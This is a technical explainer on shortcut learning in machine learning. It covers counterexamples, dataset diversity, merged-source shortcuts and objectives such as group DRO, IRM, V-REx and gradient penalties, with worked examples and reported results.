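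During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The shortcut was to go right. The training levels had many different layouts, but this didn't prevent the shortcut because the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and randomising more reduced it further. The coin's position may not need to be fully random either. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

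Results on this game need a baseline because the agent often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent in the original way on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%.

The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of counterexamples in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. About 1% was enough in a third game, where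 the cheese was usually on a dish.

They also proved that a small share of counterexamples can fail to remove the shortcut. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels are counterexamples. An agent that follows the shortcut everywhere loses reward only in those levels, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible, or 0.01 if 1% of the levels are counterexamples. If training stops once the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can end with this agent whenever $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$.

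One way to remove a shortcut is to show the rare levels where it fails more often during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that select levels by regret, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more often. In the cheese game, every regret-based method they tested worked when 1% of the levels were counterexamples. Selecting levels by regret changes the objective as much as the data, and it still needs either some counterexamples to start from or a level editor that can create them.

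A few natural counterexamples can also make a large difference in language tasks. He (2022), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, describes experiments by Tu and colleagues on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. A model can take the shortcut of answering yes whenever the questions contain the same words, but this fails for "Can a dog chase a cat?" and "Can a cat chase a dog?" The standard training set has only 247 such counterexamples. Removing counterexamples from it lowered accuracy on a test of this kind by 7.7 points, while removing random examples lowered it by 1.6. The counterexamples mattered even though the model had already been pretrained on a large body of general text.

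### Edited and synthetic examples

Editing existing examples looks attractive because nobody has to name the shortcut first. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) asked people to change a text just enough to reverse its label, such as by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. The words that stay the same then appear equally often with both labels, so they no longer predict either. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

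He's talk reports mixed results from training on such data, along with an explanation from Joshi and He (2022). Their small example starts with two reviews, "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). An editor changes the first to "The book is not good" and the second to "The movie is fascinating". A simple word-counting classifier then assigns these weights, where a plus sign favours a positive label:

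| Word | Original reviews only | With the edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| book | +1 | 0 |
| movie | −1 | 0 |
| good | +1 | 0 |
| boring | −1 | −0.5 |
| fascinating | 0 | +0.5 |
| not | 0 | −0.5 |

The edits remove the weight on "book" and "movie", as intended, but also on "good", because the editor reversed the first review by adding "not" and left "good" in both versions. Edits can therefore remove the weight on a core feature, as they would for a shortcut, when editors happen to leave that feature unchanged.

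If this explanation is right, increasing the variety of edits should help more than increasing their number. Joshi and He tested this on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When they used more kinds of edit but kept the amount of data fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose. When they added more edited pairs of the usual kind, accuracy soon levelled off.

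The edits also strengthened some shortcuts. Among examples containing a negation word, 52% were labelled as contradictions in the original data and 66% in the edited data. Among examples where the two sentences shared more than 90% of their words, the second followed from the first in 66% of cases in the original data and 77% in the edited data. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so editors working without further instructions probably did it often.

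Adding too much generated data can also cause problems. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a video model to change the backgrounds and lighting in recordings of robots while keeping the movements. The benefit did not grow steadily with the share of synthetic video, and beyond a certain share training became less stable. They developed a method that uses statistics of the images' features to choose the mix of real and synthetic video before training, which improved success rates in unfamiliar conditions by over 54%.

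New examples may also leave the shortcut in place while teaching something else. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained language models on profiles of invented people whose surnames predicted facts such as their birthplace. They added questions about unknown people with "I don't know" as the correct answer. The stronger the link between surname and fact, the less often the models declined to answer about unknown people, and increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve the problem. Among the people whose facts the models learned, surnames still predicted those facts as well as before.

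### How different the environments need to be

Variety can also come from collecting data in several environments, such as different hospitals. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much data is needed to tell core features from shortcuts in a simplified mathematical model. Each example has $d$ features, of which $k$ are core and $d-k$ are shortcuts. The core features have the same relation to the label in every environment, but the shortcuts do not.

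The formula depends on a separation parameter, $\gamma$, which measures how much the environments differ in their shortcuts. To calculate it, take examples with the same core features $x$ and find the average value of shortcut $j$ in each environment. Let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages. Then

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \Delta_j(x)^2\right]},$$

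where the average is over the values of the core features. If the shortcuts behave identically everywhere, $\gamma$ is zero.

The critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^* = C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. The product $k(d-k)$ is how many independent numbers are needed to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, so it measures how much a method has to learn. The constant $C_0$ depends on the noise and other properties of the data. With fewer than $n^*/2$ examples, every method makes large errors on some problems of this type. With more than $2n^*$, there is a method whose error keeps shrinking as data accumulate.

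Suppose there are six features, two of them core, and five environments, so that $k(d-k) = 2 \times 4 = 8$. At $\gamma = 0.2$,

$$n^* = C_0\,\frac{8}{5 \times 0.04} = 40\,C_0.$$

Doubling $\gamma$ to 0.4 makes the denominator $5 \times 0.16$, so $n^*$ falls to $10\,C_0$, a quarter of its previous value. If $C_0$ were 10, each environment would need 100 examples instead of 400.

Adding environments without making them differ more from one another does not reduce the total number of examples needed. Going from five environments to ten halves the number needed from each, so the total stays at $C_0\,k(d-k)/\gamma^2$. There must still be enough environments to vary the shortcuts in every direction, which in this model generally means at least $d-k+1$, or five in the example. If the shortcuts are related to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data identifies the core features.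 This is the multi-environment version of the earlier result that more data of the same kind leaves a shortcut in place.

In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features that the method identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many samples raised that share from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also report that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under ordinary training rose from 68% to 84% when they moved from a low-diversity to a high-diversity setting. But the high-diversity setting had removed the shared bias towards matching backgrounds, so the gain may come more from balance than from differences between environments.

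The formula assumes unlimited computing time. The paper also proves that, for some specially constructed datasets, exhaustive search can find the core feature from a manageable number of examples but no efficient algorithm can. This proof relies on the unproven assumption that a certain problem of finding a hidden sparse signal is intractable. The result also concerns worst cases. The paper describes several kinds of data for which efficient methods suffice, including data in which the shortcuts' correlations with the label visibly change between environments while those of the core features do not.

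### Merging sources can make the source a shortcut

Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that the core features have the same distribution everywhere, so each label has the same frequency in every environment. Real data sources seldom meet that condition. Merging X-rays from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia creates a shortcut that does not exist within one hospital's data. A model can then predict pneumonia by recognising the hospital, as the pneumonia detector described earlier had learned to do.

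In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, ranging from about 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine yes-or-no labels. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. For each label and each pair of hospitals, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on data from both, then tested each network on both hospitals. They grouped patients by hospital and by whether they were sick or healthy.

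Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test included that hospital, which should be the most favourable kind of addition. When the researchers kept the total number of training images the same, accuracy fell in 51% of cases, so some of the benefit in the other cases had come from the larger dataset.

Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One network could tell one pair of collections from the other with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8×8-pixel patch from the centre of the image. Networks trained to detect disease also learned internal features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data.

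A network trained mostly on healthy patients might diagnose disease less often, which could also lower accuracy for the sick. Compton and colleagues therefore compared patients for whom the hospital was a correct clue to the diagnosis with those for whom it was misleading. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second, as it would if the network were using the hospital to make its diagnoses. Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which was easier for the networks to detect, but often did harm with pneumonia, which was harder.

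### Two robot datasets and two cameras

Robotics depends heavily on merged data because one laboratory can rarely record enough alone. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 recordings of a robot putting a cup on a shelf, all filmed from the left, and another has 1,000 of it closing a drawer, all filmed from the right. The camera angle never changes within either dataset, so it carries no information there, but in the merged data it always identifies the task. A model could therefore reproduce the robot's actions in all 2,000 recordings without using the instructions. If someone films from the left and tells the robot to close the drawer, it may reach for the cup.

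Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure this kind of link with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two features are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or camera angles in common, they prove that it equals

$$\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

$C$ is the total variety within the datasets, measured as entropy. A feature with $m$ equally common values contributes $\log_2 m$. With one task and one angle per dataset, every contribution is zero, so $C = 0$ and the link is 1. With four tasks and four angles in each dataset, there are four contributions of 2, so $C = 8$ and the link falls to 1/3. But the camera angle still reveals which dataset a recording came from, which rules out half of the tasks.

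Overlap between the datasets weakens the link more directly. Suppose the developers add 1,000 recordings of a third task to each dataset, so that this task appears from both angles. Each angle now appears with two equally common tasks, and a model has to use the instruction to do better than guess between them. The normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4. Recording all the tasks equally often from both angles would bring it to zero.

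Xing and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. People rated how far the viewpoint led it to perform the wrong task, with 0 meaning no reliance on the shortcut.

| Additional training data | Reliance on the shortcut | Success with the pairing reversed |
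|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 20% |
| Computer-generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| A third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |

Adding the third object helped even though each of the original two still appeared from only one viewpoint. This was a small experiment with one arm, but simulations with three models gave similar results. Reliance on the shortcut fell when each dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints or when the two ranges were closer together.

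More variety also made matters worse in one simulation. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, and success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. Each viewpoint now identified the task exactly, whereas the original two had only narrowed it down. New viewpoints help when they vary independently of the task.

The same weakness appears in Open X-Embodiment, a merged collection of over a million robot recordings. Its datasets each vary little and overlap little with one another. In simulation, Xing and colleagues told three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection. The researchers warn that adding more data with this structure can make generalisation worse.

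### The limits of balancing

If merging datasets creates a shortcut because a label is more common in one source, one remedy is to make it equally common in both. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate of disease. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where merging had done harm, but training on the balanced pair of hospitals beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those. Where merging had already helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful images.

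Balancing also becomes impractical as the number of shortcuts grows. Each two-valued shortcut doubles the number of combinations, so $k$ shortcuts give $2^k$ combinations per class. With two classes and 50 examples of each combination per class, a balanced dataset would need 102,400 examples for ten shortcuts and about 105 million for twenty.

The rarest combinations may never turn up by chance. If each of ten shortcuts matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the others, an example that contradicts all ten occurs about once in ten trillion examples, so someone would have to construct it.

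Balancing each shortcut separately is much easier than balancing every combination, but the shortcuts can still predict the label when combined. Suppose half of the cows stand on grass in sunshine and half on sand under cloud, while half of the camels stand on grass under cloud and half on sand in sunshine. Neither the ground nor the weather alone predicts the animal, but the two together always identify it, and a neural network can learn that rule.

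Schwartz and Stanovsky made a similar argument about language in 2022. Even a dataset in which no single word predicts the label contains correlations between combinations of words and the label, and more powerful models exploit smaller correlations. They add that perfectly balancing a dataset would be undesirable even if it were possible, because some of those correlations reflect common sense and world knowledge.

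Some features help determine the label even though they don't reliably predict it. A model should ignore the name of a famous film, even if it tends to appear in good reviews, but it has to take account of the word "not", which doesn't by itself settle whether a review is good or bad. In an experiment on natural language inference, researchers balanced the training data so that the number of words two sentences shared no longer predicted the label. Accuracy still depended on whether the sentences shared many words. Pairs with few words in common require different reasoning, and balancing the labels had not given the model examples of it.

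## How can a training objective penalise a shortcut that is known?

Developers who know the shortcut can penalise it in four main ways. They can minimise the error on the worst group, favour a rule that works equally well in every environment, remove information about the shortcut from the network's internal representation, or penalise the network for responding to parts of the input they have marked. A fifth method, for text classifiers, trains the main model alongside one that is given only the shortcut. The methods differ mostly in what the developers have to know and label.

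The earlier set of 200 photographs, with 90 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 90 camels on sand and 10 camels on grass, can illustrate each method. Suppose that early in training a network classifies mainly by the ground, so it gives a cow on grass a 90% chance of being a cow and a cow on sand only 10%. The usual classification loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. This loss is 0.11 for the cow on grass and 2.30 for the cow on sand, and averages 0.33 over all 200 photographs.

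### Minimising the error on the worst group

Ordinary training works on the average of 0.33. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, works on the 2.30. It minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\,L_g(\theta).$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$. Switching abruptly to whichever group is currently worst can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$ and adjust the weights gradually. In its simplest form, a training step goes like this:

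1. Choose a group at random and draw an example from it, say a cow on sand.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1. If the four weights start at 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1, the weight for cows on sand rises to 0.30.
3. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

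If the losses stayed the same, ten draws from every group would bring the weights to 0.45 for each small group and 0.05 for each large one. The 10 cows on sand would then have nine times as much influence as the 90 cows on grass. The weight of the cows on sand shrinks again once the network does better on them than on the other groups.

At first, with the usual training settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary training. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss gets close to zero in all the groups and group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise.

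Sagawa and colleagues solved this by preventing the network from fitting every training example. They increased the standard penalty on the squared size of the weights 1,000-fold for CelebA and 10,000-fold for Waterbirds. Group DRO then reached worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. The same change made ordinary training worse, with only 21.3% on the worst group in Waterbirds, because minimising the average error favours the larger groups over the smallest when a network can't fit every example. Stopping after a single pass through the data worked about as well as the stronger penalty.

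Small groups are also easier to overfit, so another version of the objective adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The table gives the main results from 2019, after a search over all these settings. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which words such as "never" tend to appear in examples labelled as contradictions. The middle column shows results for reweighting, which here meant sampling every group equally often throughout training.

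| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Most of the gain on the two image datasets therefore comes from balancing the groups, and adjusting the weights during training adds a few points. On MultiNLI, reweighting gave worse results than not reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. They also proved that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some set of fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO, but such weights may not exist for neural networks.

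Developers have to label the group of every training example, so they must record the ground as well as the animal. The labels don't have to be fully accurate. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. But the method needs some examples from each group, so it can't help if no cow in the training set stands on sand.

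### Favouring a rule that works in every environment

Sometimes developers know which country each photograph came from but have no record of the ground the animal is on. They could apply group DRO with each country as a group, but that protects only against changes in each country's share of the photographs. If the ground matches the animal 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, the ground is still a good cue in both.

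Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, makes use of the difference between the two percentages. It looks for a representation of the image on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Checking this exactly would require solving a second optimisation problem inside the first, so the practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

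$\Phi$ is the network, which turns an image into a score, and $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$. The multiplier $w$ is fixed at 1, and the derivative with respect to $w$ shows whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the network's rule isn't the best one there, and the penalty grows.

In the earlier least-squares example, with the noise in the shape measurement still at $v = 1$ and equal amounts of data from the two countries, ordinary training on the pooled data puts a weight of 0.34 on the shape and 0.46 on the ground. The derivative is then $+0.03$ in the first country, where the scores are slightly too strong because the ground is less reliable, and $-0.03$ in the second, where they are slightly too weak. No single rescaling of the scores suits both countries. A rule that puts a weight of 0.5 on the shape and zero on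 the ground has a derivative of zero in both.

However, the penalty on the first rule is only about 0.0018 in total. The two countries' average squared errors add up to 0.68 for that rule and 1.00 for the shape-only rule, so the shape-only rule has the lower total only if $\lambda$ is above about 180. The sample code from Arjovsky and colleagues gives the penalty 100,000 times as much weight as the error.

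At each training step, the developers take a batch of photographs from each country and compute the loss and its derivative with respect to the strength of the network's scores. They then update the network to reduce the total of the losses and a penalty for nonzero derivatives. A cow on sand affects the derivative because the ground gives it the wrong score, so weaker scores would reduce its loss. Such pictures make up 20% of the cows in one country and 10% in the other, so the two derivatives differ until the network relies less on the ground. The developers need to know which country each photograph came from, but they don't have to label the sand. The method needs at least two environments, in this case countries, because in a single one the ordinary least-squares solution already has a derivative of zero.

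*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposed a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses across the $m$ environments:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

In the example, the ordinary rule has an average squared error of 0.40 in the first country and 0.28 in the second. With $\beta = 100$, the next update multiplies the first country's gradient by about 7 and the second country's by about $-5$. A cow on sand from the first country therefore has a strong influence on the network, while one from the second pushes it away from the correct answer. The penalty is meant to raise the error where the model does best. The shape-only rule does not depend on the ground, but its error is 0.50 in both countries, which is higher than the ordinary rule's error in either.

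#### Results on coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a network sorts into low (0–4) and high (5–9). They flipped 25% of the labels, so a rule that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

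| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO, with environments as groups | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Both penalties performed nearly as well as removing the colour by hand. But some of the settings in this comparison were tuned on the test environment, which developers would not have in practice. The V-REx paper found that both penalties performed about as well as ordinary training on a benchmark where settings are chosen using only the training environments.

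V-REx also works less well when some environments are inherently harder than others. If one country's photographs are blurrier, even the best shape-based rule makes more mistakes there, and the penalty pushes the network to do equally badly on clear photographs. IRM handles this better, while V-REx does better when the mix of inputs also varies between environments.

#### When the environments are too few

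Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) raised the most serious objection to both methods in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assumed unlimited data from each environment and exact solutions, so the failures they found are separate from the computational hardness described earlier. In their model, the core features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the average values of the shortcut features vary between environments. They proved that, in the linear case, IRM finds the ideal rule if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, its solution relies on the shortcuts.

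For example, suppose the two shortcuts are the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with random noise of variance 1. For cows, they average 1 and 3 in the first country and 3 and 1 in the second. Camels have the same averages with a minus sign. Each shortcut's averages change between countries, but the sum of the two shortcuts averages 4 for cows and $-4$ for camels in both. A classifier that uses the sum therefore satisfies both penalties, and it predicts the animal better than a noisy measurement of shape. In a third country where the cow averages were $-1$ and $-3$, it would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

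Colored MNIST meets this threshold because it has two training environments and one shortcut. A dataset of photographs with dozens of possible shortcuts probably doesn't, unless the developers have dozens of environments.

For more flexible models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a network can nearly minimise the penalised loss and match the ideal rule almost exactly on the training environments, yet still use the shortcuts on inputs that are different enough from the training data. The penalty can't prevent this because it depends only on what the network does with the training data. If the correlation between the shortcuts and the label is reversed in a new environment, the network's accuracy there is close to zero. The same results apply to V-REx.

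*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found a further gap between the IRM principle and IRMv1, the practical version, which can miss the right rule even on very simple problems and can do worse than ordinary training. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) extends the approach and also describes ZIN, a 2022 method that infers the environments from other information about the examples.

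### Removing the shortcut from the representation

If developers have labelled the ground, they can try to make the network discard information about it. A classifier usually has one part that turns the image into a list of numbers, the representation, and another that predicts the label from the representation. If the representation contains no information about the ground, the prediction can't depend on the ground.

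One way to do this is to add a second classifier, an adversarial head, that tries to predict the ground from the representation. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\big[L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)\big],$$

where $\theta_f$ are the parameters that produce the representation, $\theta_y$ those of the animal classifier and $\theta_d$ those of the ground classifier. $L_y$ and $L_d$ are the two classifiers' losses. The ground classifier is trained to do well, while the representation is trained to make it do badly.

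*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, a convenient way to train both at once. When the network processes an image of a cow on sand, this layer passes the representation unchanged to the ground classifier, which learns to recognise sand better. On the way back, the layer multiplies the ground classifier's gradient by $-\lambda$, so the first part of the network weakens features that help to identify sand, such as one for beige areas. The animal classifier's gradient is not reversed, so it strengthens features that identify the cow.

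Domain-adversarial training was originally designed to adapt a classifier from one collection of images to another, so a second classifier predicted which collection an image came from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) developed the method further. The method also works for a known shortcut if the second classifier predicts the shortcut instead.

#### Why independence can remove the core feature too

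The penalty would suppress the core feature, the animal's shape, along with the shortcut, because in the training data the animal helps predict the ground. Ninety per cent of the animals on grass are cows, compared with 10% of those on sand. If the representation were completely independent of the ground, the classifier would have to predict "cow" equally often on both. It could then be right on at most 60% of the 200 photographs, even though the shapes identify every animal.

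Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, deal with this by reweighting the examples before they apply the penalty. An example with label $y$ and shortcut value $s$ gets the weight

$$u(y,s) = \frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}.$$

A cow on sand gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.05 = 5$, and a cow on grass gets $0.25 / 0.45$, or about 0.56. All four groups then have the same total weight, so the animal no longer predicts the ground.

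The full objective is

$$\min_{h,\,\phi}\;\sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

Here $\phi$ produces the representation, $h$ predicts the label from it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently the representations are distributed on grass and on sand. Its square is the average similarity between pairs of images on grass, plus the average similarity between pairs on sand, minus twice the average similarity between an image on grass and one on sand. The similarity is close to 1 when two representations are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are far apart.

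If the representation records only the ground, the penalty is $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. If it records only the animal, the penalty on the weighted data is $0.5 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$, so using the core feature is not penalised. Without the weights, the animal-only representation would have a penalty of $0.82 + 0.82 - 2 \times 0.18 = 1.28$, so using the core feature would be heavily penalised.

In a training step with the weighted penalty, the cow on sand counts five times in the prediction loss. The MMD term also moves the cow's representation closer to those of animals on grass and away from those of other animals on sand.

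Makar and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

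| Training method | Test data with no link between sex and pneumonia | Test data with the same link as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| MMD penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Reweighting and MMD penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| V-REx | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The penalty improves on reweighting alone because, as in the earlier worked example, most of the information after reweighting comes from a few heavily weighted examples. The penalty builds in the assumption that sex is irrelevant, so the network has less to learn from those examples. Makar and colleagues showed that the penalty limits the weight a linear model places on the direction in which the two shortcut values differ. In an experiment with bird photographs, the penalty also helped when the training data had no correlation to remove.

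Developers have to annotate the shortcut in the training data, which must include every combination of label and shortcut value. They also have to choose $\alpha$ carefully, because a network can satisfy the penalty on the training images but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues first ruled out models whose representations still differed significantly between the two shortcut values on held-out data, then chose the most accurate of the rest.

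#### Which kind of independence to require

Comparing cows on grass with cows on sand, and camels only with other camels, also avoids the conflict with the core feature, without reweighting. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) explains when this comparison is the right one. It starts from the goal that a prediction should stay the same if only the shortcut changes, as when the same cow moves from sand to grass. Developers can rarely observe both versions, so the paper works out what the goal implies for the data they do have.

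The right penalty depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label, and a penalty that works in one case can fail in the other. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes the signs on an X-ray, it is appropriate to compare examples that share a label. When the input causes the label, as when a reader rates a text, a different condition may apply.

In the pneumonia experiment, the within-label penalty scored 0.71 on test data with no link between sex and pneumonia, while reweighting with the overall penalty scored 0.75. Makar and colleagues suspect that dividing each batch by label leaves too few examples for a stable estimate. For example, a batch of 64 photographs from the cow data would contain only about three cows on sand.

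Language models can now produce the missing versions for text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite only the parts of an input that express a known shortcut. In a biography, for example, it can change the names and pronouns but leave the description of the person's job unchanged. The correction is then made when the model is used rather than during training.

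### Penalising responses to marked pixels

Developers may also be able to mark where the shortcut is. On the photograph of the cow on sand, they could mark every pixel outside the animal. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for sensitivity to the marked pixels:

$$\text{usual loss} + \lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2.$$

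Here $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of image $n$, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the pixel is marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Ross and colleagues also include the usual small penalty on the size of the weights.

In a training step, the network classifies an image of a cow on sand. The training program then computes the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel, squares the derivatives for the pixels marked as sand, and adds them to the loss. It adjusts the parameters to reduce both the classification error and the output's sensitivity to the sand. The penalty applies only to the marked pixels, so the cow can affect the output freely.

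Ross and colleagues tested this on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images correctly. With the squares marked for the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

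Developers don't have to mark every image. On another artificial dataset, marking about 5% of the images was enough to make the network switch rules, and 50 marked images (0.2%) were enough when every training batch included some of them. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) found that a small number of rough boxes around the relevant objects, instead of exact outlines, can be effective.

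Choosing $\lambda_1$ is harder, because a model that uses the grey squares would score better on held-out data that contains the same squares. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the classification loss and the penalty are about the same size.

#### Why a small gradient is weak evidence

A derivative measures only the effect of a very small change. Suppose part of a network detects sand from the brightness of the ground, with an output that jumps from 0 to 1 around a brightness of 0.5. If sand has a brightness of 0.8 and grass 0.2, replacing sand with grass changes the output from almost 1 to almost 0. But the output is almost flat at 0.8. If the jump follows the curve $1/(1+e^{-50(b-0.5)})$, where $b$ is the brightness, its slope there is about 0.000015. Even with $\lambda_1 = 1{,}000$, the squared slope adds less than a millionth to the loss, so the network can rely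 on sand with almost no penalty.

The penalty is reliable only if the network's output changes smoothly. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that earlier methods of this type need a lot of smoothing to work, which makes the resulting models less accurate. They use the marks differently, by training the network to keep its prediction when the marked pixels change. One version of this idea is

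$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(\theta;\,x_n + A_n\odot\delta,\;y_n\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the image of size at most $\varepsilon$, and multiplying it by $A_n$ pixel by pixel restricts it to the marked region. For the cow on sand, a training step first finds a change to the sand that makes the network's prediction worse, then trains the network to recognise the cow anyway. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to turn the sand into something like grass, the detector in the example no longer escapes.

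Heo and colleagues found that this method outperformed earlier ones, and that combining it with one of them worked best. As in the least-squares example, the penalty is very similar to adding data, because the network trains on altered copies of the photograph.

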